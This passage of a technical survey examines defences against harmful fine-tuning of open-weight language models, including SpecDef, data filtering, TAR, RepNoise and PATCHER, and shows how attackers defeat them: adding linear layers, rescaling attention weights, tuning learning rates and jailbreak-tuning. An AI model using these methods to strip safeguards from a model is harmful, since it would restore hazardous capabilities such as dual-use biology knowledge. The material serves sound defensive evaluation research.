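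A training run that diverges counts as a success for the defender, just as a ruined model does in the fine-tuning game. But the attacker learns from each failure that the learning rate was too high. Most diverged runs ended at the first check, after ten steps, so fifty failed attempts would take only about 500 steps.

### The attacker's cheapest known answer

The paper also proves a limit on its own approach. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a defended model with n layers. By adding at most (k − 1) · n linear layers, an attacker can get a model with the same outputs in which the largest singular value is only

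M^(1/k)

If the layers are of similar size, this makes the model about k times as large. The usual convergence theorems give the right kind of bound here, because an attacker only has to know that some number of steps is enough.

The researchers tested the theorem on the Llama model without hazardous knowledge, with SpecDef applied to a single layer. The undefended model reached 60 per cent in 80 steps. If M is roughly equal to the multiplier, the results were:

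| Multiplier | k | Remaining singular value | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 2 | 316 | 130 |
| 10⁶ | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 10⁹ | 4 | 178 | 30 |

Training still diverged when the remaining value was 1,000, which happened with a multiplier of 10⁶ at k = 2 and 10⁹ at k = 3. So in this test, the attacker had to bring the value below a threshold somewhere between 316 and 1,000. If 316 is always low enough, k needs to rise by one each time the multiplier grows by a factor of 316. Even a multiplier of 10³⁸, close to the largest number that common formats can store, would need a k of only 16.

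A fully treated model was harder to attack. SpecDef had already increased SmolLM2-360M-Instruct from 360 million parameters to 876 million, and the attacker had to enlarge it again by factors of about 4, 6 and 10 for multipliers of 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁷, respectively. According to the paper, the effects of moderately large singular values in many layers multiply, so the attacker has to reduce each value further. If the growth in size is about k, the remaining singular values were roughly 18, 10 and 5.

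These sizes don't fit the paper's claim that the resources an attacker needs grow only with the logarithm of the multiplier. Each tenfold increase in the multiplier made the attacker's model about 1.6 times larger, as a weak security parameter would. But three approximate figures from one small model are too few to establish a trend, and the attacker may not have used the smallest model that would work. The largest version had 4.99 billion parameters, only 5.7 times as many as the defended model, so the factor of 10 apparently leaves out some layers. The average time per step less than tripled. Without SpecDef, ten steps had been enough to remove this model's safeguard, so even running many more of these slower steps would be feasible.

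Full treatment also more than doubles the size of the model that every user has to run, while only an attacker who retrains it needs the larger version. The paper also concedes that an attacker who recognises SpecDef's extra layers can cancel the change without enlarging the model.

The theorem would also apply to a better-disguised version. The paper proves that if the inputs are bounded and the network's other components don't amplify signals much, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. Any defence that depends on unlimited curvature therefore has to work through their singular values, which the attacker can reduce. The paper extends this conclusion to every defence that works by making harmful training slow. This broader claim is less secure than the theorem because it also depends on evidence that bad local minima and greater distance from the solution don't work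 as defences.

### Guarantees for particular data

SpecDef raises curvature for all training data, so it obstructs harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning. The February 2026 paper suggests that future work could link particular kinds of data to particular singular values. In July 2026, Rosati, several of the same colleagues and other researchers followed with *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. Rosati and colleagues later described the guarantees in both papers as holding "under specified attack assumptions", so they don't cover every attacker.

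The defender has only a sample of harmful examples, so a guarantee of this kind has to allow for the difference between that sample and the distribution it came from. A finite-sample guarantee does this by stating how the result depends on the number of examples. More examples reduce the sampling error, but they don't help if the attacker uses data from another distribution. In the example with two features, the extractor slows training on the harmful data the defender had in mind. If another harmful dataset has variances of 1 and 10,000, like the harmless data, the same extractor makes training on it easier.

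| Work | What the theory limits | Attack family |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, May 2025 | The distance left, from above | Constant-rate gradient descent on a linear classifier, with frozen linear features and squared loss |
| *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, February 2026 | Curvature from below, but training steps only from above | Gradient descent and Nesterov's method on smooth losses, convex ones for Nesterov |
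| *Distribution-specific curvature control*, July 2026 | Convergence, for particular data | Attacks that meet its stated assumptions |
| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, November 2026 | The loss left, from both sides, given the gradients along the way | Plain gradient descent with a constant rate below 2/σ, on a strongly convex loss |

None of the three theories whose attack families the table spells out covers AdamW, the optimiser used in most of the SpecDef experiments.

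### Accidents and attackers

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* separately evaluates slowing down training as a defense against motivated attackers (the security regime) and against accidental retraining (the safety regime). It concludes that controlling training speed can't give a guarantee in the security regime, because a capable attacker can undo it if they accept a larger model. A high training cost would still deter people with little skill or money, but not a state trying to develop weapons. For stronger guarantees, the paper points to hardware and cryptographic methods such as functional encryption.

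The safety regime concerns accidents, such as a model learning unsafe behaviour because its training happens to reward it. Users in this regime have no reason to enlarge the model, so the theorem about undoing SpecDef matters much less.

But SpecDef prevents such accidents by preventing almost all fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition for an immunized model. This may be acceptable for a model that nobody is supposed to fine-tune. The developer could then claim that training with AdamW at any of the five tested learning rates ruins the model before it becomes harmful. In the experiments on harmful answers, this claim held for Llama-3.1-8B with a multiplier of a million but failed at four of the five rates with a multiplier of 10,000.

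## Asking whether removed knowledge guarantees slow relearning

SpecDef leaves harmful knowledge in the model and tries to stop the training that would bring it out. A developer can also try to keep the knowledge out by filtering the training data, or remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject from the beginning. If that always took a long time, missing knowledge would amount to a certificate, a proved lower bound on the attacker's effort.

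### Models that never read the material

The main experimental support for this hope is *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and the others on text from which a filter had removed documents on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications.

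The filter searched for 6,178 technical terms. Its strong version dropped every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version did the same in the main stage, but in the short final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. In tests on labelled documents, the word list caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, though roughly half of what it flagged was irrelevant. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

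The researchers tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP. They removed 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models could pick the right answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the strongly filtered model scored 34.7 per cent and the unfiltered model scored 43.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In a harder format, where the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

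The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents from the subject area. They ran four attacks, each for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, with two changing all the weights and two using LoRA. The filtered models resisted far better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

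Other attacks did better. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. The researchers point out that someone who can find the passage can also read it without a model. Attacks that altered the model's internal signals while it ran also raised its multiple-choice scores, but not its scores in the harder format. Filtering also seems to work only for facts. The researchers tested smaller models from another project, whose developers had filtered out toxic text, and found them only slightly harder to fine-tune for harm than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise knowledge depends on a few documents, while a willingness to be offensive or to comply with harmful requests doesn't.

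An attack of 10,000 steps is twenty times as long as the ones TAR's developers used, but it still takes only about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the formula used earlier for training compute. That is roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one run at about $50. It also describes the result less favourably, as showing that up to 10,000 steps restore the lost performance.

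*Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more, but argues that the real obstacle would be data. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns the attacker's access to data, which a count of training steps doesn't measure. The paper also says that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects the success of the attack.

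### Two kinds of missing information

To find out whether missing knowledge could ever guarantee slow relearning, one needs a measure of what is missing. Rosati and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(A; B) = uncertainty about A − uncertainty about A once B is known

Mutual information is usually measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If A is the toss, its mutual information with B is one bit when B is an accurate report of the toss and zero when B is a separate toss.

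For data filtering, A is the harmful dataset and B is the released weights. If the filter removes the whole dataset, and the remaining data was drawn independently of it, the mutual information is exactly zero. But the model may still learn the relevant skills from the remaining data. Suppose two people each write down a thousand random addition problems, and a developer trains a model on only one list. The weights contain no information about which problems are on the other list, yet the model can probably solve them. Similarly, permitted biology texts may teach a model much of what it would have learned from the forbidden ones.

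For unlearning, the relevant mutual information is between the right answer to a question and the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from the question before producing an output. If this mutual information is zero, no program could use those numbers to predict the answer better than a guess based on how common each answer is. This is a much stronger condition than a low test score, because a model can score badly while its internal representation still contains the answers in a form that another program could read.

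Both measures describe the model at release. A version of the one-weight model shows that the first measure may reveal little about relearning. The weight starts at 0, and training includes one harmful example, whose label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and nine harmless ones with label 0. The learning rate is 0.5. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the harmless examples shrink the weight to about +0.001 or −0.001. The sign still reveals the label, so the weight contains one full bit about the harmful example in both cases. An attacker who fine-tunes at a rate of 0.1 until the loss is 0.005 needs 16 steps if the harmful example came last and 22 if it came first. The attacker would also need 22 steps if the developer had filtered out the harmful example, leaving zero bits.

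Rosati and colleagues found a similar effect of training order in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They gave it a fixed amount of training on a harmless target task at different points in a longer run. The later this training came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task after release.

### Rescaling changes the speed

The general argument uses reparameterization, which means rewriting the weights in a way that leaves every output the same. Suppose a network uses two blocks of weights, u and v, only through their product. Replacing them with u′ = αu and v′ = v/α, for some number α, then leaves the outputs unchanged. Let g_u and g_v be the slopes of the loss with respect to u and v. An attacker now trains the rewritten network with learning rate η.

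1. A small change in u′ has only 1/α of the effect of the same change in u, so the slope for u′ is g_u/α.
2. One training step therefore gives u′_new = αu − η · g_u/α.
3. Dividing by α translates this back into the original weights: u_new = u − (η/α²) · g_u.
4. The same calculation for the other block gives v_new = v − (ηα²) · g_v.

Training the rescaled model is thus the same as training the original with a different learning rate for each block. If α is 10, u learns at a hundredth of the normal rate and v at a hundred times the normal rate. The equivalence is exact at every step of plain gradient descent. AdamW largely cancels out the size of the gradient, so the factors would be nearer to 1/α and α, a weaker but still considerable effect.

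Rescaling doesn't alter either kind of mutual information. Anyone can reverse it, so the new weights reveal exactly as much about the training data as the old ones did, and the outputs, being identical, reveal exactly as much about the right answers. A bound that depends only on information must therefore give the same number for every rescaled version of a model. To be true, that number can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest version:

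bound ≤ the smallest hitting time among all the rescaled versions

The attacker here can speed up training by changing weights without changing outputs, a technique SpecDef's developers used to slow training down. As Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, the inequality doesn't by itself rule out a useful bound, because even the version that relearns fastest might be slow. To rule one out, they need a model that relearns quickly despite having no information.

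### No information, one step

Their example has a single weight, a, and the model outputs a · x. The input x is +1 or −1, equally often, and the right answer is x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and gives no information about the answer. The weight also contains no information about the harmful data if the developer left it at its starting value and trained only a separate, harmless part of the model. In that case, both kinds of mutual information are zero.

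The loss is ½(a − 1)² for either input, as in the one-weight model, so one step with a learning rate of 1 makes every answer correct. If a lower bound on the number of updates needed to relearn holds for all models with zero information, and for an attack family that includes this attack, it can't exceed one update and is therefore worthless as a certificate.

The claim fails even if a developer limits it to small learning rates on the grounds that a rate of 1 is unrealistic. Adding a second weight, so that the output is a · b · x, shows this. The table shows three versions of the same release under an attack with a learning rate of 0.01. All three have a = 0, so their outputs are identical.

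| b | Output before the attack | Steps to a loss of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | always 0 | about 410 |
| 1 | always 0 | about 150 |
| 10 | always 0 | 1 |

For any learning rate η, however small, the version with b = 1/√η relearns in one step. Limiting the learning rate is therefore useless unless the rules also limit rescaling. Rosati and colleagues point out that if b is also 0, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes either weight. That release also has zero information, but its hitting time is infinite, though an attacker could make relearning possible by setting b to 1 by hand.

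Relearning is easy here because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. It is similarly easy for large pretrained models whenever their general features suit the harmful task. But until someone retrains it, a released model still can't do better than guess if its representation contains no information about the answers.

To reproduce the effect with a real language model, Rosati and colleagues added a small classifier for news topics to Pythia-160M and set one of its matrices to zero. Every input then gave the same representation, so the removal was complete by the information measure. When they retrained that matrix, at least three of five runs passed 70 per cent accuracy after a single update. Shrinking the matrix below it to 2 per cent of its size raised the typical number of updates to 306, but an attacker could cancel this delay exactly by raising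 the learning rate. The example is rather artificial, because the removal left in place the lower matrix, which had already learned the same topics.

Their unlearning experiment is closer to practice. They taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles by topic and then trained it to forget two of the four topics, which cut its accuracy on those from 91.7 to 53.4 per cent. Relearning them took 252 updates on average, while a copy that had never had the news training needed only 75. The two models weren't equally good at the other topics, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that a model will always be slow to learn something it never learned before. Rescaling the unlearned model cut relearning in one run from 280 updates to 25. In both versions of that run, the highest of the three learning rates worked best, so an even higher one might have narrowed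 the difference.

### Rescaling the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then applied the idea to the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. The attention layers of these models compare tokens using products of two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the weights for one set by α and dividing those for the other by α leaves the products unchanged. This rescaling takes one pass through the weight file and requires no data or training.

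The attack used plain gradient descent on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions, with 100 others held out for testing. It ran for 293 updates of four questions each, about one pass through the training set. Each figure below summarises three runs with the questions in different orders, and the accuracy figures are averages after the last update.

| Model | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Training questions | Held-out questions |
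|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, rescaling was enough for the filtered model to match the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it relearn more slowly than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the material. So in this attack, a developer couldn't infer from the speed of relearning which model had the knowledge. The formula doesn't predict which direction helps, since every value of α speeds up learning in one set of weights and slows it in the other. An attacker would have to try several values, and these attempts should count towards their tuning trials.

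In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artefact of how the weights were written. Their four conditions can't establish that. The most important missing condition is an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster. In the game, the attacker chooses the best version of each model, so the fair comparison is between the fastest-learning filtered version and the fastest-learning unfiltered one. If rescaling speeds up both, the filtered model may still learn more slowly.

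The held-out scores are also less favourable to the claim. The rescaled filtered model scored 8.7 points higher than the unscaled version but 6 points lower than the unfiltered model. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, though comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise. Oddly, the "slowed" unfiltered model finished at 42.7 per cent on the held-out questions, although in the original study it answered 52.8 per cent of all the WMDP biology questions correctly before any attack. Rescaling may have made its training erratic as well as slow.

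The small budget matters even more, because the original attack ran for 34 times as many updates and used 160,000 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. If a question is about 100 tokens long, the October attack used some 2,600 times fewer tokens. Without rescaling, filtering delayed the October attack by only 25 updates, the interval between measurements. The experiment therefore shows that rescaling can erase a small delay in a short attack, but not what it would do to a model that had resisted attacks using scientific documents for thousands of steps.

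The two attacks probably also taught different things. The October attack trained on questions in the same format as the test and included the 405 that a model can guess from the options. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full benchmark, more than the filtered model's 39.9 per cent before any attack. These guessable questions account for more than half of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, so a filtered model could close much of it by learning to guess. Practice with the format alone is a less likely explanation. In the original study, training a filtered model and the unfiltered one on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, with the sensitive topics removed, raised both models' scores by only about 2 points on the questions that are hard to guess. But even false material could raise scores. Training filtered models on deliberately corrupted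 biology texts often improved their results, which the study attributes to shortcuts in the tests.

The one-weight counterexample still proves that removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning, because it doesn't depend on the experiment. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues conclude only that information removal can't certify a safeguard on its own, and they accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow attacks.

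### Filtered protein models

In a study published in October 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute and others, Maiwald and colleagues measured how much training it takes to undo filtering in protein language models of different sizes. These models learn patterns in protein sequences much as other language models learn patterns in text. Developers usually release their weights openly, and some have cited filtering as a justification for doing so, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

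The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data from which several progressively wider filters had removed a sensitive category of proteins. They then tested every model on three prediction tasks, both inside and outside that category.

Filtering lowered performance in the target category and largely preserved it elsewhere. The effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster in the target category as they got larger. On one task, going from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered models only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones in the target category, but 99 per cent as much elsewhere.

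To measure durability, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed data until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. On the task that took longest to restore, the compute needed was:

| Parameters | Operations to restore performance |
|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 150 million | 2.9 to 4.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 3 billion | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |

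The figures are ranges because there were gaps between measurements. For the largest model, the attack cost $47 to $79 and used at most about 0.4 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. The researchers checked for side effects in the 650-million-parameter model and found that the attack slightly worsened performance outside the category, but by less than a tenth of what it regained inside. A capability threshold would therefore be unlikely to stop the attack.

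Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost $5,000 to $8,000, which is within the budget of RAND's second-lowest tier of attackers. That projection is crude, since the study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same architecture. The researchers also tested only attacks that fine-tune all the weights, and they think cheaper attacks may exist.

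The largest filtered model could regain some of the missing ability without the removed data. On one task, fine-tuning it on permitted data alone closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, although the same training also improved the unfiltered model. This kind of transfer is possible even when a model has zero information about the removed dataset. Narrower filters, however, mainly affected the groups of proteins they removed, so the models had evidently relied on data about each group.

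The Institute's summary calls filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The cost figures leave out finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. A developer of protein models therefore can't claim that attackers would lack the removed data. A developer of a general language model might be able to claim this if the dangerous text is rare or takes experts to assemble. The developer should then name the data and explain why attackers couldn't get it.

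## Testing the claim against attackers who adapt

No theorem yet gives a useful minimum number of attack steps for a real language model, so developers have to rely on tests. Because a safeguard claim covers every attack within its family and budget, one attack that passes both the harm and capability thresholds refutes it. Failed attacks can't prove the claim, but they give some evidence for it if the tester knew how the defence worked, tried hard to break it, and changed tactics when the first attempts didn't work. Researchers call this kind of testing adaptive evaluation.

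### A lesson from image classifiers

Adaptive evaluation became standard advice in research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gives the wrong answer. Attackers usually find the alteration by following a gradient. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine newly published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless. The adversarial examples still existed, and attackers could find them by other means, such as estimating the gradient differently. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

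Attempts to retrain a model can fail for a similar reason. When a training run diverges, weights that would make the model harmful may still be nearby, and a run with gentler settings might reach them.

### RepNoise and TAR under ordinary changes

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two defences using the models their developers had released. They attacked only by fine-tuning, as both original threat models assumed. One defence was RepNoise, whose developers had reported that a defended model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original code always used the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful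 run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely, leaving the model near 25 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, and that the third brought it to about 45 per cent. In the reruns, the best of five runs for each attack passed 60 per cent, close to the model's score before TAR. The published scores fell within the range of the reruns, so they may well have been accurate, but an attacker would keep the best run.

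Other ordinary changes also made a difference:

- Replacing each paper's custom training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face made attacks on both defences more consistent.
- Changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training made an unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently.
- Putting the WMDP questions in the model's usual chat format, and reading its full answers, raised the first released version of TAR from 25 to over 45 per cent before any attack.
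- Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour that RepNoise had suppressed. Training TAR on the data its developers had used to preserve ordinary abilities restored much of its WMDP biology score.

Harmless data shouldn't teach a model hazardous knowledge, so both defences had probably hidden that knowledge without removing it.

Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR had resisted some attacks. The first few training steps in those runs produced very large gradients, and they suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. Smaller early steps avoided the problem. If they are right, TAR mainly disrupted one way of starting the training, much as the older image defences had disrupted one way of computing the gradient.

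TAR's developers later released a second version after finding biology text in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. The new version no longer did better in the chat format, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4 per cent for the undefended model. It would fail the stability check in the fine-tuning game even without an attack.

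The claim also shrank. According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but in the published abstract Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps". Hossain and colleagues cite a review of earlier work that found a similar gap. Developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers had confirmed several hundred at most.

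### Fifteen defences and a longer attack

Qi and colleagues showed that two defences were fragile, but other designs might have done better. In May 2026, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences in *A Few Steps Further* and grouped them into four templates, based on the loss function that each developer minimises before release.

| Template | What training encourages | Where protection may end | Examples |
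|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Staying safe when the weights or internal signals shift slightly | Beyond the shifts used in training | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Turning internal signals about harmful prompts into noise | Once further training builds new signals | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | Having a chosen property after a simulated attack | After a longer or different attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
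| Coupling trap | Getting worse at ordinary tasks while getting better at harmful ones | Where the two kinds of task no longer conflict | SEAM, SDD |

For a robust basin, the developer looks for weights θ that make the following as small as possible:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_use(θ)

L_align is the usual loss for a safe and useful model, L_use is the loss on ordinary tasks, λ is a weighting, and Δ is a limited set of shifts. A look-ahead defence minimises

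L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

where θ′ is the result of a simulated attack on θ, and R is a penalty. In TAR, the penalty is for losing the safeguard, so the attacked model should stay safe. In CTRAP, it is for staying useful, so the attacked model should collapse.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share a weakness, because each prepares for a limited attacker and nothing enforces the protection after release. Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove the defences fail. Machine learning models often generalise beyond their training examples, and TAR's developers reported that it resisted attacks of 500 steps after training against simulated attacks of only 64. Each defence has to be tested against longer attacks than it was designed for.

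They therefore applied six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way. Each run used LoRA to train the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times, taking 3,375 steps. The earlier formula for training compute puts each run at about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations at most, or under two hours on the single GPU assumed there. They measured harm and capability at 21 points during each run.

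In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative, because the comparison with release counts even the smallest rise, which was 0.022. After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, the six defended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one scored 0.528, so the defences had made practically no difference to harm.

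The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr-7B, whose harm score never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But its capability score before the attack was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr, so the defence had already removed more than a third of the model's measured ability. Some other attacks increased harm but reduced capability. VAA on Qwen3-8B reached a harm score of 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while its capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, which is close to random guessing on four-option questions and would leave an attacker with little use for the model. CTRAP is supposed to make the model collapse, but on Zephyr at the highest learning rate, the harm score rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

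Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful training. Their results suggest that the delay was often small, because in most defended runs harm rose over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model. The study can't show how quickly an attack could succeed, since the learning rate was still rising during the first 337 steps. Each combination had only one run, and none of the six defences came from the information-removal template. The attack lengthened training without adding new examples, so an attacker with more examples might do better.

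### TamperBench

A fixed attack recipe may favour one defence over another, so TamperBench, the benchmark that Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026, searches for good settings separately for every model and attack. Of its nine attacks, two train on harmless data to imitate accidents, six train on harmful data in various ways, and one leaves the weights unchanged but alters the model's internal signals while it runs.

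The main comparison covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published defences. A search program tries 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 attempts in total. The benchmark keeps the most harmful result within the MMLU-Pro limit described earlier.

Every one of the 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular style of prompt, was the most effective attack on 14 of them. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. A developer with limited time could therefore learn most of what matters by testing only ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen settings. In smaller trials, the attacks worked about as well on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

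A high score after an attack doesn't by itself show that the attack removed a safeguard. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone had tampered with it.

Hossain and colleagues also implemented seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. On the two models already trained to follow instructions, four of the defences changed the average harm score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10 per cent, yet harm after the attacks still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The defences used the default settings from their original papers, so a developer could object that only the attacks had been tuned.

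To meet that objection, the researchers tuned two defences against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. Booster then reduced the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but every tuned version still had a harm score of at least 0.82 under the full-strength LoRA attack. A developer could fairly claim that Booster protects Qwen3-8B against the weak attack, which resembles a customer fine-tuning on data with a few bad examples, but not against someone trying to remove the safeguard.

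The choice of grader also affects the result. With the benchmark's main grader, the TAR model released by its developers lowered the worst harm score by only 0.12. The same model looks considerably stronger with a smaller grader trained to imitate the main one, averaging 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues used a small grader of this kind, so their scores of around 0.5 don't mean that their attacks were weaker than those in TamperBench.

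### Attacks that take no training steps

A defence against fine-tuning may do little to stop other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested the defences TAR and SEAM against inexpensive, well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. In their summary, success rates rise from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark.

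The detailed results are more mixed. Models defended with TAR answered 29 per cent of the harmful requests in one benchmark before any attack. TAR also held up better than SEAM. On another benchmark, the most effective single method succeeded on 26 per cent of requests with TAR, 73 per cent with SEAM and 85 per cent with neither. These figures favour the attacker, because the method counted as successful on a request if any of up to 96 variants worked. However, ten variants chosen in advance achieved about 85 per cent of the full success rate on average. Kuo and colleagues also trained the defended models themselves, so the results may not carry over exactly to the versions the original developers released.

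Like rescaling the filtered models, these methods require no training steps, so a budget measured in training steps does not limit them. A claim limited to fine-tuning still holds after these results, but it no longer implies that the model is hard to misuse.

### The defenders' reply

If short simulated attacks give too little protection, a developer can simulate longer ones. TAR makes this expensive because it needs new simulated attacks throughout training. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which uses each simulated attack many times:

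1. Train a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps.
2. Record the displacement δ, the difference between the copy's weights and the model's.
3. Train the model for 1,000 steps to respond safely both at its own weights, θ, and at θ + δ.
4. Repeat the whole cycle 15 times.

The training loss in step 3 is ½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ), where L measures how badly the model predicts safe responses. The whole process took 2.25 hours on a small model, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

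The one-weight model shows a possible weakness. Its published weight is 0.125, and three attack steps at a learning rate of 0.5 move it by 0.766. The developer lowers the weight to −0.383, the best compromise between safety at that weight and safety after a shift of 0.766. But an attacker who starts from −0.383 is further from the harmful label, so the gradient is larger and each step moves the weight further. The attack now takes four steps instead of three, and it still takes four after further cycles lower the weight to about −0.78. A large model has far more room to adjust, so PATCHER may find weights that harmful training affects less, but this too has to be tested.

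In the main test, the attacker trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. Over five runs with different random seeds, PATCHER's model complied with an average of 21 per cent of harmful requests across three benchmarks, compared with 51 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. PATCHER's model could still learn mathematics from the harmless examples.

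The researchers then tried attacks with different settings, losses, data orders and fine-tuning methods. PATCHER did well against several of these, but changing the learning rate exposed a weakness.

| Learning rate, as a multiple of the default | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 45% |
| 5 | 80% | 64% |
| 10 | 70% | 59% |

PATCHER reduced harmful compliance by nearly three-fifths at the default rate, but would reduce it by only about a fifth against an attacker who chose the best of the four rates. When the attacker used DPO, a loss that rewards the model for preferring harmful answers to refusals, PATCHER did little better than ordinary safety training, and in one case slightly worse. The choice of harmful data also mattered. After training on the Toxic-DPO dataset, PATCHER's model complied with 71 per cent of the requests in one benchmark,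 while the model with ordinary safety training complied with 76 per cent.

The choice of judge affects the result even more. The main results use one language model, Qwen3-Max, to decide which answers are harmful. With each of four other judges, PATCHER still did better in the same comparison, but the reduction was only 22 to 27 per cent. Most of the difference arises because the other judges rated the model with ordinary safety training as much less harmful than Qwen3-Max did.

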